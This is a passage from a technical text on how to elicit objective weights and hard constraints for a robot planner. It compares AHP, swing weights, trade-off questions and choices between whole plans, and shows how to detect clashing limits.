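The opposite error is more annoying for the stakeholder. Suppose someone extremely prefers safety to speed and extremely prefers speed to energy. Taken as ratios, these answers imply that safety should have 81 times the weight of energy. The scale stops at 9, so the person enters 9 for that pair too. This ranking is coherent, but $q$ is 9 and the consistency ratio is 0.48, nearly five times the ceiling.

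With three objectives and a random index of 0.58, the consistency ratio stays within 0.10 only if $q$ is between about 0.36 and 2.76. A person who strongly prefers safety to speed (5), strongly prefers speed to energy (5) and extremely prefers safety to energy (9) narrowly fails, with a $q$ of 2.78 and a ratio of 0.101.

Asking these people to revise their answers can make the weights worse. The person in the first example meant weights in the proportion 81 to 9 to 1, or 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The answers they could enter give 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04. If they then lower the first two preferences to 5 and 4, they pass the consistency check with a ratio of 0.06, but their weights become 0.74, 0.19 and 0.06. These are further from what they meant than the weights that failed the check.

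A tool can tell this case apart from the circular one because all three preferences point the same way and only their sizes are inconsistent. It makes sense to insist on a revision when the directions conflict, and otherwise to show the person the resulting weights and ask whether they look right. If safety really matters 81 times as much as energy, the group might also ask whether energy belongs in the formula.

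### Known faults of the eigenvector

*Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) reviews five ways the eigenvector method can go wrong. None of them affects the robot, because with three objectives the eigenvector always gives the same weights as the row geometric mean, which has none of these problems. The problems matter for anyone who uses the eigenvector method with more objectives.

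One fault is that the answer can depend on which way round the question is put. Instead of asking how much more important A is than B, an interviewer could ask how much less important B is than A. The answers carry the same information, and a respondent who gives the same ratios should get the same weights. Bozóki and Csató show that this can fail with five objectives. In their example, the person's preferences for the objective in each row over the one in each column are:

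| Preference for | over B | over C | over D | over E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| B | – | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| C | – | – | 9 | 5 |
| D | – | – | – | 1 |

The next table gives the resulting weights. The geometric means in its last row are a new calculation from the same answers.

| Weights in per cent | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector, "how much more important?" | 36.6 | 39.0 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
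| Eigenvector, "how much less important?" | 40.6 | 36.4 | 15.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Geometric mean, either question | 38.7 | 37.3 | 16.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

B ranks first when the question asks how much more important one item is than another, and A ranks first when it asks how much less important. The consistency ratio is about 0.08, so the usual check would not have caught this. For a planner, the change in the size of the weights matters more than the change in their order. A's weight moves by four percentage points because of a wording choice that few people would think of as a decision.

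A stranger fault is non-monotonicity, which means that raising a person's preference for an objective can make it fall behind another. Csató and Petróczy found an example with six objectives and one variable answer, $\alpha$. A fraction means the person prefers the column's objective to the row's.

| Preference for | over second | over third | over fourth | over fifth | over sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
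| First | $\alpha$ | 8 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Second | – | 1/5 | 1/9 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Third | – | – | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| Fourth | – | – | – | 7 | 8 |
| Fifth | – | – | – | – | 1/9 |

When $\alpha$ is 0.3, the first objective has a weight of about 6.96 per cent and the fifth about 6.91. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 means that the person now rates the first objective higher relative to the second, with all their other comparisons unchanged. But the first objective's weight falls to about 6.95 per cent and the fifth's rises to 6.99, so the first drops one place, below the fifth. This can't happen with the geometric mean, because the change increases the first row's product, reduces the second's and leaves the other four unchanged.

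The fault is rare. Csató and Petróczy checked all 24,137,569 possible matrices for four objectives on Saaty's scale and found no case of it. In random matrices with five to ten objectives, raising some answer by one step changed a rank in the wrong direction in 0.5 to 1 per cent of matrices, but never in a matrix with a consistency ratio below 0.2. The example above has a ratio of about 0.4, so the tool would have sent it back.

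The eigenvector's ranking can also depend on which numbers represent the verbal judgments. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) gives an example from a NASA manual on deep-space habitats. Astronauts marked which of two capabilities mattered more, and the analysts entered each mark as a 2. For the first six capabilities on the list, the eigenvector then puts trash removal ahead of a room table, 0.163 to 0.162. Entering the same marks as 6 puts the table ahead, 0.147 to 0.137. The geometric mean ties the two whichever number is used.

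The geometric mean keeps the order of the weights but not their sizes. If "very strongly" stood for 4 and "extremely" for 5, the robot's safety weight under either method would be 0.69 instead of 0.80. Since a planner uses the sizes, switching to the geometric mean does not remove the arbitrariness of the verbal scale.

Another fault is that the eigenvector weights can sometimes be changed to fit some of a person's answers better and none worse. In one of Bozóki and Csató's examples with four objectives, a person prefers the first to the others by factors of 2, 4 and 7, and the eigenvector weights imply 1.96, 3.63 and 6.52. Raising the first weight by about 2 per cent turns these into 2.00, 3.71 and 6.66, which are all closer to the person's answers, and no other comparison fits worse. The remaining fault, group incoherence, concerns merging several people's answers, so it belongs in the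 discussion of averaging weights.

Neither method guarantees weights that agree with every comparison the person made. Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, generated 50,000 random matrices of each size and counted the pairs that the weights ranked the opposite way from the direct comparison. With five objectives, this happened to 34.0 per cent of pairs under the eigenvector and 30.7 per cent under the geometric mean. With ten, it happened to 42.4 and 37.1 per cent. People's answers are far more consistent than random ones, so these rates are a poor guide to how often reversals happen in practice, but the geometric mean produced fewer of them at every size above three.

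Bozóki and Csató do not establish how often the faults cause problems with real matrices. Even so, there is little reason to program anything other than the geometric mean, because it is easier to compute, agrees with the eigenvector in the robot's case and avoids all five faults. The consistency ratio still requires the eigenvalue, which a tool can calculate separately.

### When someone adds a plan or an objective

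The longest-running dispute about AHP concerns rank reversal, where adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. Rank reversal arises when analysts use AHP to score the options as well as to weight the objectives. In the original version, the options' scores on each objective sum to 1, so adding an option lowers the scores of all the others.

Suppose safety and speed have equal weights, the detour is 3 times as good as the corridor on safety, and the corridor is 4 times as good as the detour on speed. The corridor scores 0.25 on safety and 0.8 on speed, the detour scores 0.75 and 0.2, and the corridor wins by 0.525 to 0.475. Now add a second corridor identical to the first. Each corridor scores 0.2 on safety and 0.44 on speed, and the detour scores 0.6 and 0.11. The detour now wins with 0.36 against 0.32 for each corridor, so the robot switches to the longer route only because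 the shorter one has a duplicate.

Mazurek and Calvo credit Belton and Gear with first describing the problem, and report Saaty and Vargas's reply that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. R. W. Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, also defended some reversals, and distinguished measuring options against each other from measuring them against a fixed standard. The defence has some force where scarcity is part of an option's value, as when a buyer likes a coat less after seeing ten people wearing it. But a duplicate corridor doesn't make the first one slower or more dangerous, so it is hard to see how the defence could apply to a route planner.

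Saaty and Vargas also proposed an "ideal mode", which divides each score by the best score on that objective. The corridor then gets 0.67 and the detour 0.63, with or without the duplicate. A new option that beats the current best would still change the scale. Wohlrab and Garlan's procedure uses AHP only for the weights and never scores a plan by comparing it with another, so it avoids this problem as long as the scoring functions have fixed ranges.

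The defence is much better when a person adds an objective. Suppose the person in the published example, who had speed slightly ahead of energy, now adds privacy. They strongly prefer safety to privacy (5), moderately prefer privacy to speed (3), and rate privacy equal to energy (1).

| Geometric mean weights | Safety | Speed | Energy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objectives | 0.799 | 0.105 | 0.096 | – |
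| Four objectives | 0.686 | 0.076 | 0.094 | 0.143 |

Energy now has a higher weight than speed, although the person never revised their answer comparing the two. The new answers indirectly suggest this order, because they rate privacy as 3 times as important as speed but only as important as energy. The method weighs this indirect evidence against the direct answer, which is reasonable. The consistency ratio is only 0.05, so the tool would not flag the answers as inconsistent, but it could usefully point out the change and ask the person to confirm it. If the answers were perfectly consistent, the old weights would all shrink by the same factor and keep their order.

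Removing an objective on which every plan scores the same doesn't change the ranking in a weighted sum with fixed scores, if the designer scales up the remaining weights in proportion. Every plan's total falls by the same amount and is then multiplied by the same factor. Mazurek and Calvo list such removals as another source of reversals, but with fixed scores the order can change only if the remaining weights change relative to each other, for instance because the tool recalculates them from a smaller matrix.

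### Asking fewer questions

Comparing every pair of ten objectives takes 45 comparisons, and a tired person is unlikely to answer the last ones as carefully as the first. Csató and Petróczy cite advice from Saaty and Ozdemir to compare no more than about nine items at once.

AHP reduces the number of comparisons by arranging objectives in a hierarchy. The designer sorts the objectives into groups, and the stakeholder compares objectives within each group and then the groups with each other. An objective's final weight is its weight within the group multiplied by the group's weight. Two groups of five need 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 answers. The drawback is that a single comparison determines how all the objectives in one group trade off against those in the other, and comparing "people's comfort" with "running costs" is vaguer than comparing collisions with watt-hours.

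Jafar Rezaei's best-worst method, published in 2015, keeps the single list. The person first names the most important objective, $B$, and the least important, $W$. They then compare $B$ with every other objective and every other objective with $W$, on the same scale from 1 to 9. This takes $2n - 3$ answers, or 17 for ten objectives. In the linear version that Rezaei published a year later, a solver looks for positive weights summing to 1 that make the largest error, $\xi$, as small as possible:

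$$\min \xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad |w_B - a_{Bj} w_j| \le \xi, \quad |w_j - a_{jW} w_W| \le \xi \quad \text{for all } j$$

For the published robot example, with safety as the best objective and energy as the worst, this gives 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09, close to the AHP weights. It requires as many comparisons as AHP there, since $2n - 3$ is also 3 when $n$ is 3. Each objective in the middle can still be checked for consistency, because $a_{Bj} \times a_{jW}$ should equal $a_{BW}$. But all the weights depend on which two objectives the person names as best and worst at the start, and the ceiling of 9 causes the same problem as before.

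The other possibility is to leave gaps in the matrix. The weights need only $n - 1$ answers, as long as these link all the objectives together. In the robot example any two of the three answers will do, and depending on which one the person skips, safety's weight comes out at 0.78, 0.80 or 0.82. With more answers than the minimum, the tool can choose the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{answered}} \left( \ln a_{ij} - \ln \frac{w_i}{w_j} \right)^2$$

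which gives the row geometric mean when the matrix is complete.

The shorter sets lose the chance to catch mistakes. Each answer beyond the minimum can be predicted from the others, so the tool can compare that prediction with the person's actual answer.

| Question set for ten objectives | Answers | Answers beyond the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 45 | 36 |
| Two groups of five | 21 | 12 |
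| Best-worst method | 17 | 8 |
| A ring, each objective compared with the next | 10 | 1 |
| A chain, the ring without its last link | 9 | 0 |

If the comparisons form a chain, a slider moved the wrong way distorts the weights without being detected. The tool can detect an inconsistency when the comparisons form a ring, but any of the ten answers could be the wrong one. A practical compromise is to start with a ring, add a few comparisons across it, and then ask further questions about the pairs where the answers disagree most.

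## Asking about trade-offs over stated ranges and between whole plans

An analyst using AHP asks a person how strongly they prefer safety to energy. Decision analysts object that the question has no definite answer, because it leaves out how much safety and how much energy. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call the question inadequately defined and add that importance weights have no mathematical definition. A weight's meaning depends on the worst and best levels chosen for the scale.

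If the scores are straight lines and $R$ is the width of each range, the number of watt-hours the robot will spend to avoid one collision is

$$\frac{w_{safety}/R_{safety}}{w_{energy}/R_{energy}}$$

If safety has a weight of 0.8 over a range of 0 to 2.5 collisions, and energy has a weight of 0.1 over a range of 50 Wh, one collision lowers utility by 0.32 and one watt-hour lowers it by 0.002. Avoiding a collision is therefore worth 160 Wh. If an engineer then narrows the collision range to 0 to 0.05, because no route in the building has more than 0.05 expected collisions, the same weights make avoiding a collision worth 8,000 Wh, enough for more than 500 trips by the detour.

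Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, worked out how the weight should change instead. If the new range covers $T$ times as much value as the old one, a weight $w$ should become

$$w' = \frac{T w}{T w + (1 - w)}$$

and the other weights should keep their proportions to each other. Here $T$ is 0.05/2.5, or 0.02. Safety's weight should fall from 0.8 to about 0.07 and energy's should rise from 0.1 to 0.46, which keeps a collision at 160 Wh.

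### What people do when the range changes

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt then tested whether people make this adjustment. In their first experiment, 24 psychology students weighted six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a gas plant. The students were told to take the ranges into account, giving the least important attribute 10 points and the others multiples of that. The experimenters then changed the range of one attribute in each problem, such as the number of break-ins a year, and asked for new weights. Four students couldn't follow the procedure. The other 20 gave 40 answers, of which 19 moved in the right direction and one was correct. Because the required changes were small, the students' weights led to a different best option from the correct weights in only 3 of the 40 cases.

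The second experiment, with 69 students, was much simpler. It described three cars that differed in fuel economy and weight, and an experimenter who considered fuel economy twice as important. Every car's mileage then doubled, from 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon to 20, 40 and 60, which should have changed the importance weights from 2:1 to 4:1. In the first group, 24 of 34 students said the weights should stay the same, and five gave the right answer. The instructions for the second group said clearly that the weights had to change, but 14 of the 21 students who gave usable answers changed them in the wrong direction.

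Fuel economy is an awkward example, since going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves twice as much fuel per mile as going from 20 to 60. A student thinking about petrol bills had a good reason to lower the weight. But the experimenters had supplied scores that rose evenly with mileage, and concern about petrol bills can't explain why 24 students wanted no change.

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments on whether the form of the question affects how much weights adjust to the range. Direct importance weights barely adjusted. Weights from swing questions and trade-off questions, both explained later in this section, adjusted more, but still less than they should have. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1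 means full adjustment. Direct weights scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-off weights between 0.63 and 0.78.

An index of 0.62 may not be good enough. In an example from Monat, a buyer choosing among cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100 gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If the cheapest car scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, their totals are 7.0 and 3.0, even though the most expensive car is better on everything else and costs only $200 more. A full adjustment lowers the price weight to 0.18, and the most expensive car then scores much higher than the cheapest. An adjustment of 0.62 lowers the price weight only to 0.51, and the cheapest car still scores higher, by 5.07 to 4.94.

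Monat therefore recommends giving up on adjustment. The analyst should fix the ends of each scale at levels the person considers terrible and excellent, whatever options are available, and then ask for ordinary importance weights. Fixed ranges are a good idea for a planner anyway, but it is less clear that importance weights will fit them. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Monat also worries that asking about swings over a fixed range would count the range twice, but this seems mistaken. The weight has to match the range in the scoring function, and the simplest way to ensure this is to state that range in the question.

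### The reply from AHP's defenders

Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argue that the weights in AHP represent importance and that critics are wrong to treat them as scaling constants. They say some criteria have acquired an importance that doesn't depend on any particular set of options. Their example is the high priority people give to rationality.

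This view has some merit as psychology, since people can rank objectives without seeing any options, and Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that they do so with some plausible range in mind. But the planner still multiplies the weight by a score, so the weight works as a scaling constant whatever the person meant by it. If the safety expert imagines a range that ends in a broken leg, and the programmer's range ends at 2.5 gentle bumps, the formula applies the expert's 0.8 to a different range from the one the expert had in mind.

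### Swing weights

A swing weight measures the value of moving an objective from the worst to the best level of a stated range. The interview with the end user could go like this, using the ranges from the scoring section.

1. The interviewer describes a mission that is at its worst on everything, with 2.5 expected collisions, 30 minutes and 24 Wh.
2. The end user may move one measure to its best level. They choose collisions, from 2.5 to 0, and this swing gets 100 points.
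3. Next they would cut the time from 30 minutes to 10. They say this is worth 60 per cent as much as the first swing, so it gets 60 points.
4. The last swing, from 24 Wh to 4 Wh, gets 40 points.
5. The interviewer divides by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The interviewer can then convert the weights back into collisions and minutes. One collision is worth 0.5/2.5, or 0.2 of utility, and one minute is worth 0.3/20, or 0.015. The end user's weights therefore imply that avoiding one expected collision justifies about 13 extra minutes. If that sounds wrong to them, they should revise their points.

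Parnell and Trainor also mention Edwards and Barron's shortcut, SMARTER, in which the person only ranks the swings. A standard formula turns the ranks into weights, which for three objectives are always 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. This is quick, but it gives the same weights to someone who barely prefers the first swing and someone who cares about little else.

AHP can keep its pairwise format. *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 1996) shows that AHP becomes a variant of ordinary value measurement if its questions ask about differences in value. In the robot's tool, the labels at the ends of the slider would change from "safety" and "energy" to "expected collisions from 2.5 to 0" and "energy use from 24 Wh to 4 Wh". The person would say which improvement they value more and by what factor. The comparison matrix, the geometric means and the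 consistency check work as before.

Salo and Hämäläinen (1997), in the journal version, point to the harm still done by the 1-to-9 scale's upper limit and fixed steps. The end user's true ratios are 1.67 for collisions over time, 2.5 for collisions over energy and 1.5 for time over energy. If the slider accepts only whole numbers and they enter 2, 3 and 2, the weights become 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. With the original weights the corridor beats the detour by 0.68 to 0.67, but with those from the rounded ratios the detour wins by 0.69 to 0.67. A tool should therefore let people enter any ratio.

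Better wording doesn't guarantee better answers. Parnell and Trainor report that their students say they understand swing weights but then go back to judging importance, especially for measures they think they know well. Their remedy is a grid with importance across the top and the size of the range down the side. The group places each objective in a cell before anyone assigns numbers. One objective must get more weight than another if it is higher on one dimension and at least as high on the other. In a quiet building, safety would go in the cell for high importance and a small range, which makes a modest weight easier to accept. The grid takes some preparation. For a study of about 100 US Army installations, three experienced analysts spent several hours defining "importance".

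### Trade-off questions

A trade-off question asks for a quantity instead of a ratio. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to compensate for a loss on another, and lists 12 mistakes people frequently make when stating one. The mistake that matters most here is calling one objective more important than another without considering how much the options differ on each, which Parnell and Trainor discuss by quoting a 1999 book by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa.

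The standard procedure comes from Keeney and Raiffa. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) sets it out step by step. The person first ranks three imaginary missions, each with the best value on one measure and the worst on the other two. The ranking shows which objective matters most over the stated ranges, and for the end user it is again safety. The interviewer then presents two missions and adjusts one number until the end user finds them equally good.

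| Question | First mission | Second mission | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time against collisions | 2.5 collisions, 10 minutes, 24 Wh | $x$ collisions, 30 minutes, 24 Wh | $x = 1.0$ |
| Energy against collisions | 2.5 collisions, 30 minutes, 4 Wh | $x$ collisions, 30 minutes, 24 Wh | $x = 1.5$ |

The two missions in the first row have equal utility, and 1.0 collisions has a safety score of 0.6, so speed's weight is 0.6 times safety's. In the second row, 1.5 collisions has a safety score of 0.4, so energy's weight is 0.4 times safety's. Since the weights sum to 1, they are 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for speed and 0.2 for energy, as before. For $n$ objectives, this method takes $n - 1$ answers after the ranking.

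The weights are calculated by putting the answers through the scoring function for safety, so if the function's shape is wrong, the weights will be wrong too. People also tend to adjust too little from wherever they start. Suppose the end user starts at 2.5 collisions and stops at 1.2 and 1.7, when their considered answers would have been 1.0 and 1.5. Safety then gets a weight of 0.54 instead of 0.50. This is consistent with another of Fischer's findings, that trade-off questions gave the most important attribute more weight than direct ratings or swing questions did.

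Sun and colleagues tested this bias on 336 people choosing apartments with three attributes. The weights shifted significantly depending on whether people adjusted the most important attribute or traded the others off against the least important one. Asking both sets of questions and using a solver to find the weights that best fit all the answers reduced the bias, because the two sets tend to produce errors in opposite directions. For the robot, this adds one question: how far must the time fall from 30 minutes to be worth the whole energy swing?

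Swing weights seem to have the opposite fault. Sun and colleagues describe earlier work by Rezaei, using a task with known correct weights, in which swing weighting gave too little weight to more important attributes and too much to less important ones. This makes it hard to tell which method is closer to the correct weights when they disagree, as they often do. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, had each participant in an Internet experiment use five methods, including AHP, swing and trade-off questions. The five methods tend to give the same person different weights, even though all of them can rest on the same theory.

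### Choosing between whole plans

Another approach is to show people two complete plans, ask which one they prefer, and work out which weights would explain the choice. Every answer rules out some combinations of weights.

Suppose the safety expert sees the corridor (1.25 expected collisions, 12 minutes, 8 Wh) and the detour (0.25 collisions, 22 minutes, 14 Wh) and picks the detour. If the expert's utility is a weighted sum of the straight-line scores, this means that

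$$0.4\,w_{safety} > 0.5\,w_{speed} + 0.3\,w_{energy}$$

Only about 25 per cent of possible weight combinations satisfy this, and all of them give safety a weight of at least 0.43. Choosing the corridor would have left the other 75 per cent.

A good next question rules out about half of the remaining combinations of weights, whichever answer the expert gives. For example, the expert could compare the detour with an imaginary route that has no collisions, lasts 26 minutes and uses 18 Wh. This route scores 0.1 more than the detour on safety and 0.2 less on time and on energy, so the expert should prefer it only if safety's weight is above two thirds. Preferring it leaves 11 per cent of the original combinations, and preferring the detour leaves 14 per cent.

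The person never sees a weight or a range. If a programmer later changes the ends of a scale, the tool can recalculate the weights from the same choices. Von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments give this approach some support. When the range changed, using regression to infer weights from judgements of whole options was less biased than using direct ratios. But a single careless answer can rule out the person's true weights, and the method assumes that a weighted sum describes what they want.

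Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used this method to find out how people want the United States to allocate donor hearts. A points system already used for lungs, and under consideration for hearts, ranks patients by a score whose weights come from AHP. The AHP questions ask people to compare patient attributes such as blood type and distance from the donor. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends. They asked instead about the results of a whole allocation policy and used an optimiser to find the rule that achieves them. The equivalent for the robot is to ask about collisions and minutes rather than whether it should avoid corridors.

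Each screen in their study showed two sets of outcomes in natural units, such as 9.7 or 10.4 years of life gained per donor heart. The six outcomes also included survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups and the distance each heart travels. People chose one side or answered "too close to call".

The algorithm that picks the questions has two phases. In the first, the person answers up to 30 questions, each chosen to cut through the middle of the weights that are still possible. This works quickly in practice but can stall. The second phase uses the fact that, among outcome profiles that are vectors of equal magnitude, the one a person likes best points in the same direction as their weights, so finding the favourite reveals the weights. The algorithm generates millions of such profiles, has the person compare enough of them to rank a small sample, and discards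 every profile that the ranking rules out as the favourite. On average, each round eliminates at least half of the remaining profiles.

This gives a guarantee that the first phase lacks. For $d$ objectives and any chosen error $\epsilon$, the returned weights are within $\epsilon$ of the true ones when both are vectors of length 1, and the expected number of questions is at most of the order of

$$d^2 \log^2(1/\epsilon)\,\log\big(d \log(1/\epsilon)\big)$$

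plus the questions in the first phase. Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that no method can do it with fewer than the order of $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ questions.

The guarantee assumes that people answer without error and that their utility is a weighted sum. If the second assumption is weakened to say only that people prefer more of each good thing, finding the best outcome for even two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

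Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the questions, with an error target of 0.05. They needed 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. The researchers left out people who gave up, which happened after about eight questions. The learned weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers to ten further random questions, or 80 per cent without the "too close to call" answers. Most of the misses were close calls, since accuracy rose to 91 per cent when the researchers allowed errors of up to 0.1 in utility.

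Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing. Language models that read these explanations predicted at most 79.2 per cent of the group's answers, compared with 82.3 per cent for the weighted sum. So the weighted sum predicted answers well here, even though the Bochum stakeholders rejected what it implied about their energy system.

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility function. In a simulation using real records from April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95 per cent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy. A much simpler rule, which gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life, achieved 92 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on knowing the exact weights, though the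 trained policy did better for both disadvantaged groups. All three percentages measure success by the elicited utility function, so they can't show whether that function is right.

The study also illustrates why weights mean little without ranges. Waiting-list survival had the second-highest average weight, 0.28, and one of the sample questions compared survival rates of 53.5 and 67.4 per cent. In the simulation, survival was between 87.3 and 87.6 per cent under every policy, so despite its weight it had almost no influence on which policy was best.

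Answering forty questions is a lot of work for someone who only wants a robot to vacuum their office. Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, in *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, treat each question as an action with a cost and let the planner decide whether and when to ask it. A robot tour guide might ask whether a visitor likes the outdoors only when it has to choose between a park and a museum. Similarly, if the corridor and the detour are the only routes and the detour is better under every remaining combination of weights, the robot has no reason to ask anything more.

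### Judging one objective at a time

Comparing whole plans means weighing every objective at once, which a study of walking robots suggests can be hard even for a language model. In *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares two recordings of a simulated four-legged robot and picks the one that shows better walking. Chen and colleagues checked its answers on 100 pairs against a reward function written by an expert. When the model made a single overall choice, it matched the expert's function on 63 per cent of pairs. With a separate prompt for each objective and a majority vote over repeated answers, it matched on 88 per cent for tracking the commanded speed, 76 per cent for stability and 98 per cent for smoothness.

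Part of this gap may arise because the model and the expert weigh stability against speed differently, which would lead to different overall verdicts even if the model perceived every recording correctly. The separate judgements were still useful for training, since robots trained on them walked as well as or better than those trained on the expert's function on all four types of terrain.

But separate judgements can't supply the weights. Chen and colleagues set them by hand, at 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness on flat or wavy ground, with smoothness raised to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. These weights are even harder to interpret than importance weights, because the training method sets the scale of each learned score according to how predictable the judge's answers are. A weight of 1.5 therefore has no fixed meaning in metres per second. For the robot vacuum, one-at-a-time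 comparisons could help with a hard-to-define measure, such as how considerately it moves around people, but the stakeholders would still have to say how many minutes that is worth.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Answers for 3 and 10 objectives | Difficulty for the respondent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise importance (AHP) | 3 and 45 | Easy | The answer ignores the range |
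| Swing points | 2 and 9, after a ranking | Moderate | People go back to judging importance; weights come out too even |
| Pairwise swings | 3 and 45 | Moderate | People ignore the stated range; a capped scale distorts large ratios |
| Trade-off questions | 2 and 9, after a ranking | Hard, since each answer is an exact quantity | The top objective gets too much weight; errors in a scoring function carry over |
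| Trade-offs in both directions | 3 and 17, after a ranking | Hard | Errors in several scoring functions carry over |
| Choices between whole plans | About 40 for 6 objectives | Simple to answer, but there is a lot to compare | People tire or give up; careless answers mislead; a weighted sum may not fit |

For three objectives, pairwise swings look like the best starting point. They require no more answers than Wohlrab and Garlan's current questions, they keep the consistency check, and the only new work is writing the ranges on the sliders. With ten objectives, swing points or trade-off questions are more realistic.

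Whichever method a group uses, two or three added choices between whole plans are a useful test, provided the weights predict a clear winner in each. The corridor and the detour would be a poor test for the end user, whose weights put them only 0.01 apart, because a small error could reverse their order. If the end user rejects a plan that their weights put ahead by 0.2, the weights or the scoring functions need rechecking.

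## Collecting hard constraints and finding conflicts among them

Unlike a badly chosen weight, a single badly chosen constraint can rule out every plan. Before collecting constraints, the group needs a way to distinguish them from strong preferences.

### Constraint or strong preference

The simplest way to tell a hard constraint from a strong preference is to ask what the robot should do if no plan meets the limit. Suppose the end user demands a speed of at least 2 m/s and the robot can only manage 1.9. The demand is a hard constraint if the user would rather the robot stayed in its dock, and a strong preference if they would still want the job done. A strong preference belongs in the scoring function, perhaps as a steep drop in score just below 2 m/s.

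An interviewer can also test whether a limit is hard by offering a trade, such as asking the safety expert whether any saving in time or energy would justify 2.6 expected collisions instead of 2.5. If so, 2.5 isn't a hard limit, though some higher number may be.

Some limits are hard regardless of what the stakeholders would accept. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between hard ethics, such as safety and certification, and soft ethics, such as privacy, autonomy and fairness, which allow trade-offs. The labels fit individual limits better than whole topics, because data-protection law makes some privacy limits as hard as any safety limit.

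When outcomes are uncertain, the constraint "never runs out of energy" has to be reworded as something the planner can check, such as "has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of running out." Constraining the average remaining charge isn't enough, because a plan can leave an average of 5 Wh in the battery and still strand the robot on one trip in ten.

Each constraint should also be recorded with its reason, because the reason often shows that the limit is on the wrong quantity. The end user requires 2 m/s in order to meet deadlines, but on a 500-metre route a robot moving at 1 m/s would meet a 10-minute deadline while keeping to the safety expert's speed limit.

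Knowing the reason for a limit also helps the group see who could change it. New experiments might justify raising the safety expert's 1 m/s limit, but the collision limit is based on a rule, SAFETYLEG363, which only those responsible for it can change. In Wohlrab and Garlan's study, four of the 14 participants looked for the reasons behind other people's entries, and several said they especially liked having them.

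### Limits on one measure

Conflicts are easy to find when the limits concern the same measure. Let $l$ be the highest lower bound anyone has set and $u$ the lowest upper bound. The limits can all hold if and only if

$$l \le u$$

The two speed limits fail this test, since $l$ is 2 m/s and $u$ is 1 m/s. Both battery limits are lower bounds, so the stricter one, 5, supersedes the other. The weaker limit is worth keeping on record because it applies again if the energy expert withdraws the stricter one.

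Wohlrab and Garlan's tool stores these tests as rules for Drools, a program that applies a rule whenever its conditions hold. In plain words, the rule for superseded lower bounds is:

```
when   A is a lower bound on some measure, and nothing supersedes A yet
       B is a lower bound on the same measure, with a higher value
then   tell the users that B supersedes A
       add A to the list of limits that B supersedes
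```

Each rule has a priority number that determines which runs first when several apply. The rule that finds conflicts can also settle them by removing the limit of the stakeholder with less authority. Participants found limits easy to enter, but took more than 30 seconds on average to judge whether the tool had correctly explained a superseded or removed limit.

### Limits that clash across measures

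The interval test does not compare limits on different measures. Suppose the robot must carry a parcel along a 1,200-metre route. The end user wants it delivered within 10 minutes, and the energy expert says the battery has 45 Wh of usable energy. The robot uses 0.03 Wh per metre at 1 m/s and 0.05 Wh per metre at 2 m/s, and its use per metre rises linearly between those speeds.

Each limit can be met on its own. At 1 m/s the trip uses 36 Wh but takes 20 minutes. At 2 m/s it takes exactly 10 minutes but uses $1{,}200 \times 0.05 = 60$ Wh. No speed satisfies both limits, but the interval test doesn't detect the conflict because one limit is on time and the other is on energy. The job would require another 15 Wh or a deadline of a little over 14.5 minutes.

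Checking the limits two at a time can miss conflicts. Suppose the robot can also take a 900-metre shortcut through a loading bay at 1.5 m/s, arriving in 10 minutes and using 36 Wh. Then the safety expert bans the robot from the loading bay.

| Limits kept | A plan that meets them |
|---|---|
| Deadline and energy | Shortcut at 1.5 m/s: 10 minutes, 36 Wh |
| Deadline and loading-bay ban | Long route at 2 m/s: 10 minutes, 60 Wh |
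| Energy and loading-bay ban | Long route at 1 m/s: 20 minutes, 36 Wh |
| All three | None |

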